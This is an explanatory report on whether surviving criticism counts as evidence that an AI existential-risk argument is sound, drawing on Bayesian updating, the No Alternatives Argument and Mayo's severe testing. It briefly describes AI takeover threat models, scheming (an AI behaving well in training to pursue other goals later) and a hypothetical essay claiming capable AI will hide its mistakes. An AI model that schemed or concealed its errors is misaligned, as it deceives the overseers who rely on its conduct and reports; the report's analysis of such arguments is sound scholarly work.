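# Survival of criticism as evidence that an AI risk argument is sound

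## The question and its terms

Survival of criticism is a common informal test of an argument. People who use it infer that an argument is probably right because others have tried to refute it and failed. The test carries unusual weight in the debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. The central arguments concern machines more capable than any that now exist, so experiments on present systems can test some premises but cannot settle the arguments. People therefore have to rely on reasoning, and those who cannot check every step of it look at how it has fared with critics.

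Some people who take AI risk seriously ask others to refute the argument for it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". When nobody responds to such a request with a convincing answer, it is natural to count that in the argument's favour. The question here is how much it should count, which depends on who considered the argument and what flaws they would have noticed.

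### One argument, taken apart

A compact example comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, put the outline together from her reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI, and then attacked it. In brief:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed: it will steer toward some outcomes and away from others.
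2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.
4. So if people build superhuman AI, the future will likely be bad.

Lines 1 to 3 are premises, which are statements offered in support of a conclusion, and line 4 is the conclusion. Grace's outline leaves the conclusion implicit, but AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 version with Grace as its main author, states it.

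For the first premise, Grace cites the economic value of systems that pursue objectives and the chance that training will produce such systems even if nobody intends it. For the second, she notes that nobody has a usable description of human goals, that a goal like maximizing a company's revenue could be profitable for years before it became deadly, and that nobody knows how to give a powerful system any particular goal. The third rests on either of two scenarios, one in which superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly or one in which AI systems gradually gather power and resources until they control the future.

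Logicians judge such a structure in two steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains that a deductive argument is valid if its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. An argument can be valid even when its premises are false, as this one is: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, therefore all toasters are time machines. Grace's outline would also be valid without the words "likely" and "probably", because it would then be a chain of if-then steps.

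With the hedges restored, the chain no longer guarantees its conclusion. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are meant only to give some grounds for it. Grace's outline is inductive. If "likely" means a 60 percent chance at each step, given that the earlier steps hold, the probability that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so three likely steps need not make a likely conclusion. At 90 percent per step, the probability is about 73 percent. The rest of this report therefore uses "sound" slightly more broadly, for an argument whose premises are true and support its conclusion to the degree claimed.

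The strength of the claim can change within a single page. The AI Impacts version concludes that superhuman AI is likely to bring about a future as bad as extinction if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. It then describes the probability of the premises as unclear and gives a "non-negligible probability" overall. A critic could refute the claim that such a future is likely without refuting the claim that its probability is non-negligible.

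A refutation is a criticism that shows a premise to be false or a step not to follow, while a rebuttal only attempts to show this. Grace's own objections show how hard it can be to tell them apart. She objects to the second premise by disputing a well-known claim that human value is "fragile", so that an AI with nearly human values would still create a worthless future. The usual example is an AI whose values leave out one component entirely, such as boredom. Grace replies that machine learning does not make that kind of error, since programs that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. If learned values are as close to the original as generated faces are, the second premise is doubtful. But Grace says nobody knows how close the values would need to be, so her reply remains a rebuttal.

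Another of her objections is to the inference. The goal-directedness that companies will pay for may be mild, like that of an employee who tries to make a shop profitable within the usual rules, while the second premise requires a system that would seize control of everything to get its way. If "goal-directed" means different things in the first and second premises, both can be true without the conclusion following. She also reruns the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. The result looks much the same, yet few people expect corporations to end the world, which suggests that the original argument is missing something but doesn't show where.

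Grace calls most of these points gaps and adds that other writers may have filled them in work she has not read. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists dozens of rebuttals of the wider case. Some hold that superintelligence will never arrive, others that it could not take over or would not want to, others that researchers will solve the problem in time, and a few that a takeover would be a good thing. Many of these contradict one another, so they cannot all be right, but the case fails if any one of them is. Anyone who calls the case "unrefuted" has therefore judged that every rebuttal is wrong, and that judgment may be mistaken.

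### Three claims that recur

Several supports in Grace's outline have a literature of their own.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would want some of the same means, such as power and self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He reasoned that an agent with almost any goal that lies in the future has grounds to stay in existence, because it can then keep working toward that goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines a convergent instrumental goal as something useful for a wide range of final goals.

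"Instrumental convergence" covers claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that they would in fact pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank to get it. Only the third claim is strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe, so it matters which claim critics have failed to refute.

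A counting argument holds that an outcome is likely because far more possibilities lead to it than to its alternative. The best-known one in this field concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) uses the word for AIs that do this to gain power. As Carlsmith describes the argument, a model that does well in training without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers that training could produce.

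According to the coherence argument, capable agents will act as if they were maximizing expected utility (choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability), because others could exploit them if they didn't. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this exploitation with someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. That person would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money.

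### Soundness, truth and reasons to act

People who argue over whether an AI risk argument has survived criticism often have three different questions in mind: whether the argument is sound, whether its conclusion is true, and whether the risk deserves action.

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reasons that all popes live in the Vatican, that John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and that John Paul II is therefore a pope. Every statement was true during his papacy, but the reasoning is invalid, because it would also show that a gardener living in the Vatican was a pope. The conclusion that AI poses an existential risk does not depend heavily on any one argument, because several others support it. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* contains eleven, and the argument from badly motivated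 AI systems is only the first. Another is that competition can leave every party worse off and that AI may intensify it. This argument needs no premise about the goals of AI systems, so a complete refutation of Grace's outline would not affect it.

An AI risk argument can be sound without predicting what will actually happen. The 2024 version of the outline assumes that nobody takes special measures against the danger, because its purpose is to help people decide whether to take them. The argument could be sound and the future could still go well because people believed the argument and acted on it.

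Whether to act on an argument is a separate question from whether it is sound. According to AI Impacts, a successful argument would be evidence that the problem merits resources, but the decision would also depend on whether anyone can do much about it, when the danger will arrive and what other problems compete for the same money. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that an outcome like extinction would be so catastrophic that it calls for special attention even while experts disagree about its probability, if only to make sure that the probability is minute. Thorstad wants a stronger argument, because governments and donors have given this risk unprecedented attention and he thinks attention on that scale should rest on a correspondingly strong case. These views can both be right, since an argument too weak to justify a large public programme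 may still be strong enough to justify funding research into whether it is sound.

Survival under criticism bears directly on the first question only. It reaches the other two at second hand, and loses force on the way.

### How a record stays empty

"Survival" here means that no refutation of an argument is publicly known after some period. This can come about in four ways.

An argument may survive criticism because nobody qualified has examined it. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* alleges something close to this about a premise of the coherence argument. According to the essay, readers could have found the error by looking up the cited theorems, yet it seems to have stood for more than a decade.

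An argument may also survive criticism because qualified people looked for flaws and found none, which is what its defenders usually have in mind. There may have been no flaws to find, or the critics may all have missed the same flaw for the same reason, because they trained in the same places or took the same assumptions for granted. Such a flaw is a shared blind spot. The natural remedy is an outside critic, a qualified person who does not share the author's community, training or background assumptions.

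In the third case, someone found a flaw but did not publish it. They may have told no one, or only mentioned it to a colleague. Much of the discussion behind Grace's outline took place in private conversation, and later readers cannot find objections raised there.

In the last case, someone has published a refutation that identifies the flaw, but it has not changed the supporters' minds. They may not read the journal or comment thread where it appeared, or they may have read it and mistaken it for another weak rebuttal.

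These cases look alike from outside, but they differ in their detection rate, which is the chance that, if an argument is flawed, someone finds the flaw, publishes it and is heard. Detection requires every step, so the rate can be low even when each step is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a flawed argument has a 70 percent chance of attracting a qualified reader, that such a reader has a 70 percent chance of seeing the flaw, and that publishing it and then being heard each have a 70 percent chance too. The detection rate is then about 24 percent, and roughly three in four flawed arguments would appear unrefuted.

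Three terms from probability theory describe how a clean record should change a person's mind. The prior is how strongly the person believed a claim before making an observation, and the posterior is how strongly they should believe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which takes them from one to the other, is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a ratio of two, someone who began at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67 percent, while someone who began at 10 percent should move only to about 18 percent. With a ratio of one, the observation is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's belief, as with silence about an argument that no qualified person has read. For survival in general, the ratio depends on the detection rate.

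People hold four competing views on how strongly surviving criticism supports an argument. The first is that survival is measurable evidence, and anyone who can estimate how likely critics are to find an existing error can work out how much to raise their confidence. The second is that survival counts only if the argument passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. The third is that critics select themselves. People who reject an early step stop reading, which is called dropout filtering, so mostly believers reach the later steps and their silence is weak evidence that those steps are sound. The fourth is that when able and motivated opponents produce only weak rebuttals, their failure is a sign that no strong one exists.

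## The view that going unrefuted is measurable evidence

An old objection to treating survival as measurable evidence is that doing so is an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Philosophers since John Locke have treated this kind of argument as a fallacy.

The standard example of an argument from ignorance is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". But scientists reason in much the same way when they call a drug safe because no one has found side effects, and few people object. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that such arguments can be legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, concluded that the ghost argument is weak because the tests for ghosts are insensitive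 and most people already think ghosts are improbable. A drug trial is a better test, because a toxic drug would probably have made some patients ill.

### Searches that could have succeeded

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small to detect from Earth, and asked whether anyone should believe in it because nobody can disprove it. As Young, Madsen and Yousefi point out in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (2023), people on Earth would lack evidence about the teapot whether or not it existed. The lack of evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one.

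*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of someone who sees no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. That person has reason to think that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. The inference only works if the person looked, and it fails if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up tracks. Critics who raise their objections only in private have the same effect, because someone looking for objections would not find theirs.

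Most searches for a refutation are partial. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) describes a staff picnic whose organizer reports that a colleague named Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no reason to expect Smith. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. Similarly, how strongly the lack of a refutation supports an argument depends on how many qualified readers have reported back.

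People seem to follow this logic without instruction. Participants in Oaksford and Hahn's experiment found 50 negative tests more convincing than one. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 undergraduates to rate inferences out of 10. The average was 3.4 for inferences like the one about Smith, and 6.2 for the inference that a book is in the library because the catalogue does not list it as absent. Young and colleagues described a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Their 325 participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence of a finance minister than from that of a junior member of parliament, who might not have known the answer. People aren't always convinced by what should convince them, but in these studies they roughly were.

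Some logicians object that citing an argument's survival shifts the burden of proof from the person making a claim to those who doubt it. Hahn and colleagues reply that this objection labels the weakness of a bad argument from ignorance without explaining it. A thorough search that finds no flaws is a reason to believe the argument, so a person who cites one has met the burden of proof. Critics who think the search was poor should object to the search itself.

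### How far belief should move

Suppose 300 of 1,000 arguments that look about equally good are sound. Critics with a detection rate of 0.5 refute 350 of the 700 flawed arguments and never mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. That leaves 650 survivors, of which 300, or 46 percent, are sound.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let s be the prior probability that an argument is sound and d the detection rate. A sound argument is certain to survive, while a flawed one survives with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

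P(sound | survived) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

The vertical bar means "given that". Hahn and colleagues apply a fuller version of this formula to a drug that passes its safety tests. Here "flawed" replaces "toxic", and the detection rate replaces sensitivity, the chance that a test reveals a toxic drug.

With a prior s of 0.3, a detection rate d of 0.1 gives a posterior of 0.32, a rate of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a rate of 0.9 gives 0.81. The likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − d), or about 1.1, 2 and 10 in these cases. Surviving a mediocre search (d = 0.5) therefore raises the posterior by much less than half as much as surviving an excellent one (d = 0.9). Someone who began with a prior of 10 percent would reach only 53 percent even with a detection rate of 0.9.

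Rates that high are hard to reach because detection requires four steps. If the chances are 0.5 of getting a qualified reader, 0.4 of that reader finding the flaw, 0.5 of publication and 0.8 of being heard, the detection rate is their product, 0.08. Survival would then raise a prior of 30 percent to just under 32 percent. Even if every qualified reader were certain to find the flaw, the detection rate would be only 0.2 and the posterior 35 percent, because most flaws would still be lost at the other three steps. Experiments with reviewers can measure how often readers find a flaw, but the other three probabilities are harder to observe.

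More critics strengthen the evidence if they fail independently. Ten critics who each have an 8 percent chance of exposing a flaw have about a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of exposing it between them, and if none does, the posterior rises to about 50 percent. The calculation does not hold if the critics share a blind spot, because they will then all miss the same flaw.

So far, critics have made no mistakes about sound arguments. In practice, a clever but mistaken rebuttal can persuade people that it is a refutation. Let f be the chance that this happens to a sound argument. Sound arguments then survive with probability 1 − f, and the formula becomes:

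P(sound | survived) = s(1 − f) / (s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − d))

With s at 0.3, d at 0.5 and f at 0.2, survival raises the probability of soundness to 41 percent instead of 46. If f equals d, survival is not evidence either way, and if f is larger than d, it counts against the argument. That could happen if sound arguments attracted many hostile readers, one of whom eventually wrote a persuasive but mistaken rebuttal, while flawed arguments went unread.

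Critics also sometimes reject sound arguments, so an argument that people believe they have refuted may still be sound. With the same numbers, the chance of that is about 15 percent. A reported refutation is still usually stronger evidence than survival. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive test result is stronger evidence than a negative one when the test rarely gives false alarms but often misses real cases. At those odds, if critics catch half of all flawed arguments and wrongly reject a tenth of sound ones, an apparent refutation makes an argument 83 percent likely to be flawed, while survival makes it only 64 percent likely to be sound.

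### When nobody finds an alternative

A closely related problem arises in physics. String theory, a proposed account of all physical forces, makes claims that no current experiment can test. Many of its supporters trust it anyway, partly because long efforts to find a promising alternative have failed. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out to prove that such a failure can count in a theory's favour.

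Their proof concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The failure to find an alternative bears on this only indirectly, through the unknown number of alternatives that exist, because string theory makes no predictions about whether physicists will succeed. If there were many alternatives, scientists would probably have found one by now, so their failure suggests that there are few. And if there are few, the theory they did find is more likely to be the right one.

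The proof makes five assumptions. First, someone who already knew the number of alternatives would learn nothing more about the theory from the failed search. Second, the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's difficulty, which here also covers the scientists' abilities and resources. Third, extra alternatives never make failure more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate. Fifth, there is at least one pair of possible numbers of alternatives for which both failure and the theory's adequacy are less likely under the larger number. Together, these assumptions imply that failure raises the probability of the theory, even for people who suspect that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they are not certain of it. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more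 general version without the assumption of independence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many. It has an 80 percent chance of being adequate if it has none and a 20 percent chance if it has many, so its overall chance is 50 percent. If rivals exist, a search has a 50 percent chance of missing them all. A search that finds no rivals then raises the theory's chance of being adequate to 60 percent.

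Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find a rival theory, even if many exist. A failed search then raises the theory's probability only to 54 percent, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 50 to 57 percent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure may support the claim that a problem is beyond current science more strongly than it supports the theory, and they have no general proof that it won't.

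When an argument goes unrefuted, that is evidence that it is sound, but also that flaws of this kind are hard to find. A long record without refutation therefore counts for much less when nobody knows how good the critics are. Suppose critics have either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of detecting a flaw each year, with even odds on which rate applies throughout. If an argument starts with a 30 percent probability of being sound, one year without a refutation raises that to 46 percent, and raises the probability that the detection rate is the low one from 50 to 72 percent. After ten years, the probability that the argument is sound is still only 71 percent. If critics were known to have an independent 50 percent chance each year, it would be 99.8 percent.

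The proof that a failure to find alternatives supports a theory does not establish how strong that support is. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof cannot guarantee more than negligible support, which would not help a physicist decide whether to trust string theory. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, had already conceded that nobody can show the argument to be significant on its own, and that it needs help from one or both of two others. One is that similar theories from the same field later passed experimental tests. The other is that the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies the same requirement to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast.

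In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replies to Menon that the necessary starting beliefs about the number of alternatives are plausible in a successful research field. That reply is hard to apply to AI risk. Particle physicists can point to earlier theories that experiments later confirmed, but arguments about machines that do not yet exist have no comparable record. Dawid and colleagues see the same difficulty in philosophy, where theories have no history of empirical testing to show how much weight a lack of alternatives deserves.

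Some physicists doubt that alternatives are ever lacking. Oriti (2017) works on quantum gravity, where several approaches compete. In *No alternative to proliferation*, he argues that a community can say it has no alternative only after setting aside ideas that are less developed or that violate requirements it has chosen. The claim then reflects a consensus the community reached on other grounds, and citing it as new evidence reinforces that consensus. People who call an AI risk argument unrefuted can make the same mistake. If they have dismissed every rebuttal because of their own assumptions, the lack of an accepted rebuttal adds no evidence beyond those assumptions.

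Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the proof is circular because it assumes that a theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer rivals. An empiricist who thinks that only observations of a theory's subject matter can support it has no reason to accept this assumption. Scientists do not choose theories at random, so the number of rivals alone should not affect how likely a theory is to be right.

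Van Basshuysen describes ten mutually exclusive hypotheses, each with a probability of 10 percent. The first five imply some background claim, and the others imply that it is false. Ruling out the first hypothesis makes the background claim less likely, and van Basshuysen concludes that the second through fifth hypotheses should fall slightly, to 9.9 percent each. This looks like a mistake, because ruling out one of ten equally likely hypotheses raises each of the others to 11.1 percent. Those figures already reflect the background claim's lower probability, so lowering them to 9.9 percent counts the same evidence twice.

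The charge of circularity does not depend on that example, so an empiricist can still make it against Dawid and colleagues. It is weaker against the formula for survival, which assumes nothing about the number of rival theories. Survival counts as evidence as long as critics are more likely to reject a flawed argument than a sound one, and anyone who thinks criticism is worth reading already believes this. Menon's objection applies fully to the formula, because a detection rate of 0.08 makes the support from survival close to negligible.

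### From the argument to its conclusion

Even a large gain in confidence that an argument is sound may have little effect on the probability of its conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the relation between the two for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. Then:

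P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is correct. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

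Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers per 100,000. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. By that estimate, journals retracted only about one in 16 to one in 160 of the papers they would have retracted under that scrutiny. The true rate of serious flaws should be higher, because some flaws go unnoticed or do not warrant retraction.

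These figures don't indicate what prior to give an AI risk argument. They describe papers that had passed peer review in a field with data, whereas Grace's outline depends on premises about machines that nobody has built. Also, if the prior were 99 percent, surviving criticism with a detection rate of 0.5 would raise it only to 99.5 percent.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance of making a dangerous particle below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps and relied on similar collisions that cosmic rays cause throughout space. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be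 about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

The safety case was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence that such collisions are harmless. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. They corrected the reasoning and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original estimate.

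A conclusion is safer when several independent arguments support it. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to worry. Black holes would evaporate, stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and any that were both stable and neutral would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

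Ord and colleagues still considered the matter unsettled. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the flaw term, P(X | not A) P(not A), to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. They admit that their own reasoning could be wrong, but someone who gave it only a 10 percent chance of being right should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

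In most AI risk arguments the probability of catastrophe is far higher, and the same formula has a much milder effect. Suppose that a catastrophe is 40 percent likely if an argument is sound and, because of other considerations, 20 percent likely if it is flawed. Suppose also that surviving criticism affects the conclusion only by changing the probability that the argument is sound. If that probability starts at 30 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 26 percent. Survival with a detection rate of 0.5 raises the probability of soundness to 46 percent, but the chance of catastrophe only to 29 percent. With a detection rate of 0.08, the chance of catastrophe stays at 26 percent after rounding. A complete refutation would lower it to 20 percent.

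The conclusion's probability rises more when it has little other support. If a catastrophe were 1 percent likely without the argument, its starting probability would be about 13 percent, and the argument's survival with a detection rate of 0.5 would raise it to 19 percent. In both cases the change equals the increase in the probability that the argument is sound multiplied by the difference between P(X | A) and P(X | not A).

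Surviving criticism can make the largest relative difference when an argument implies that the risk is tiny. Suppose an argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe and is 90 percent likely to be sound, but the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if it is flawed. The overall chance is then about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the argument's figure. If the argument survived criticism that had about a 91 percent chance of detecting a flaw, its probability of being sound would rise to 99 percent and the overall chance of catastrophe would fall by a factor of ten.

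## The view that only a severe test counts

The philosopher Karl Popper thought we should ask what tests a theory has withstood, not how probable it is. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had stood up to serious attempts to refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, scientists may keep such a theory until it fails a test or a better one replaces it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that Popper did not count corroboration as evidence of truth. A strict follower of Popper would therefore have no use for the probabilities of soundness that the updating formula produces.

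### Corroboration and severity

Popper's favourite example of a serious test was Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition, which measured how much the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different amounts, so at least one of them had to fail. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, a psychoanalyst can cite a repressed desire, and if another man dives in to save the child, the psychoanalyst can say that he has sublimated the same desire. Because the theory fits whatever people do, Popper did not count its fit with either case as evidence for it.

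A theory that rules out more is easier to refute, and for the same reason less probable. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which one forecaster predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts it on the third, fourth and seventh. Of the roughly one billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, 4,060 fit the first forecast and only one fits the second. The second is much less likely to come true, but far more impressive if it does. Like the first forecast, the claim that "AI might cause a catastrophe" is hard to refute, so going unrefuted gives it little support.

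Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks Popper never defined severity adequately. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, sets two requirements for a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be very probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls this probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

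Deborah Mayo uses her own weight as an example. Before a trip to Britain, she steps on three scales, which agree with one another and all show three extra pounds when she holds three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show that she has gained at least four pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. If she had not gained weight, at least one scale would almost certainly have shown no gain, so the claim that she has gained weight has passed a severe test.

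A cancer study at Duke University did not test its model severely. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had built a computer model to predict how each patient's tumour would respond to treatment, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials of the treatments it chose. A student objected that the developers had kept the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the original samples. The model passed its check, but would have passed whether or not it worked. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test".

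### What a severe critique needs

Mayo writes mainly about data, but she describes formal statistics as a small part of severe testing (Mayo 2024). Her general rule is that there is evidence an error is absent to the extent that a procedure very capable of detecting it has found nothing. Criticism can be such a procedure, but the critics' good faith is not enough to make it one, because a sincere attempt to find flaws may still have little chance of finding them.

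A critique is severe only if the argument's premises are precise enough to be wrong. The critics must be able to find an error, have enough time to look, and get some reward for finding one. Someone must also publish the outcome, whatever it is.

Suppose an essay argues that sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to hide their mistakes, because developers reward systems whose work passes inspection and hiding a mistake is often easier than fixing it. Three years later, nobody has published a refutation.

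The essay's conclusion is too vague to be proved wrong. If a critic produces a system that admits its mistakes, the author can answer that the system was not capable enough, or that a tendency allows exceptions. Critics could test the conclusion if the author rewrote it to say that most systems that can do a day's programming unaided will hide at least a tenth of the mistakes they notice.

A precise hypothesis can gain much more support from a successful prediction than a vague one. Van Dongen and colleagues described a hypothetical trial of two treatments for traumatized veterans. The vague hypothesis was that one treatment had a success rate below 50 percent and the other had a rate above 50 percent. The specific hypothesis was that the rates were 20 to 30 percent and 70 to 80 percent. When the results matched both hypotheses, data from eight patients favoured the specific one by a factor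 of 4.4 over a model that allowed any rates. Data from 40 patients favoured the vague one over the same model by a factor of only 3.9.

However, the rewritten essay's critics are AI researchers, who may lack the expertise to find its flaw. For example, the essay might wrongly assume that whoever makes a mistake is better off hiding it than fixing it. Inspectors who check work at random and punish concealment can make hiding it the worse choice. A specialist in auditing would probably notice this, but a hundred AI researchers might all miss it. Mayo describes a similar case in medicine. Many studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, but the women who took it were healthier and better educated to begin with, and repeating the studies could not reveal this bias. A large randomized trial eventually found that the therapy increased the risk.

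An auditor who did come across the essay would have little reason to answer it. Checking the premise might take two weeks, but the discussion ended after two days, and a reply would do nothing for the auditor's career.

Finally, if one auditor read the essay carefully and found nothing wrong, and another saw the flaw but told only a friend, outsiders could not distinguish either of them from an auditor who never read it. Even critics who want to publish may have trouble doing so. When researchers at another cancer centre found that the Duke model predicted no better than chance, medical journals were reluctant to print their report, and it eventually appeared in a statistics journal. The trials ended only after Potti was found to have exaggerated his honours on his CV.

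On Mayo's view, then, the essay's three years of survival are no evidence that its argument is sound. The author could test the argument more severely by paying several auditing specialists to spend a month on it, offering a bonus for any error that a neutral judge accepts, and publishing every report. If the specialists found nothing, that would be evidence for the premise about hiding mistakes, but not for premises outside their expertise.

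### A little credit or none

A Bayesian would give the essay a little credit as long as its critics had some chance of exposing a flaw, but Mayo would give it none, because she regards evidence as "lousy" when the method had only a slim chance of exposing a false claim. Once a test reaches a minimum severity, she gives more credit the more severe it is, though her definition doesn't include a number for that minimum.

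For a single weak test, this disagreement is mostly about words. Van Dongen and colleagues use a conventional scale on which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 is only "anecdotal" evidence. If sound arguments always survive, survival is more than anecdotal evidence when the detection rate exceeds two-thirds, and it becomes strong evidence at 90 percent.

Weak tests can also add up to a strong one if each critic's chance of missing a flaw is independent of the others'. A Bayesian reaches this conclusion by counting each critic's small contribution, which is a good reason not to discard them. Mayo can reach it too by treating all the critics as one test, as she does with her three scales.

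The severe-testing and Bayesian views differ more sharply when someone has selected the survivor. Suppose an author publishes ten flawed arguments, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being refuted, and then promotes one that survives. The chance that at least one survives is 99.9 percent. Mayo compares such methods to an investment fund that picks several portfolios at random and advertises only the best, and she thinks the selection ruins the evidence. For a Bayesian, the promoted argument's survival still has a likelihood ratio of 2, whatever happened to the other nine.

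The Bayesian calculation is right if the prior was right, but how the other nine arguments fared is evidence about the prior. If 30 percent of the author's arguments were sound, critics should have refuted three or four of the ten. A reader who learns that critics refuted eight has reason to trust the author less. Someone who sees only the promoted argument cannot make that correction, so Mayo is right to ask how it was chosen.

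Van Dongen and colleagues concede that once a result is in, the Bayesian measure of evidence does not depend on how severe the test was. They reply that severity belongs in the design of a test, where researchers should choose precise hypotheses that make clearly different predictions. They also object that Mayo's measure leaves out context. In one of her examples, a plant normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. If the average reading is 152, the claim that the water is above 153 has a severity of only 16 percent. The severity would still be 16 percent if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though a reading of 152 would then be alarming. But Mayo's method would also give a severity of about 97 percent to the claim that the water is above 150, and the plant's managers could act on that.

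Mayo objects in turn that a claim can do well in a comparison merely because its rival is bad. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white over that rival by an infinite factor. Yet it hardly tests the 90 percent figure. Similarly, an AI risk argument that has survived one poor rebuttal has hardly been tested. Mayo recommends that Bayesians also report how severely a claim has been tested, even if only in words.

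Any such report is hard to assess because nobody knows how good a discussion is at finding errors. Severity is hard to specify even in statistics. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* contains the complaint that significance levels give the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, whereas severity requires the probability if it is false, and that Mayo was slow to explain how to compute it. There is at least a formula for tests of water temperature, but there is none for the severity of a comment thread.

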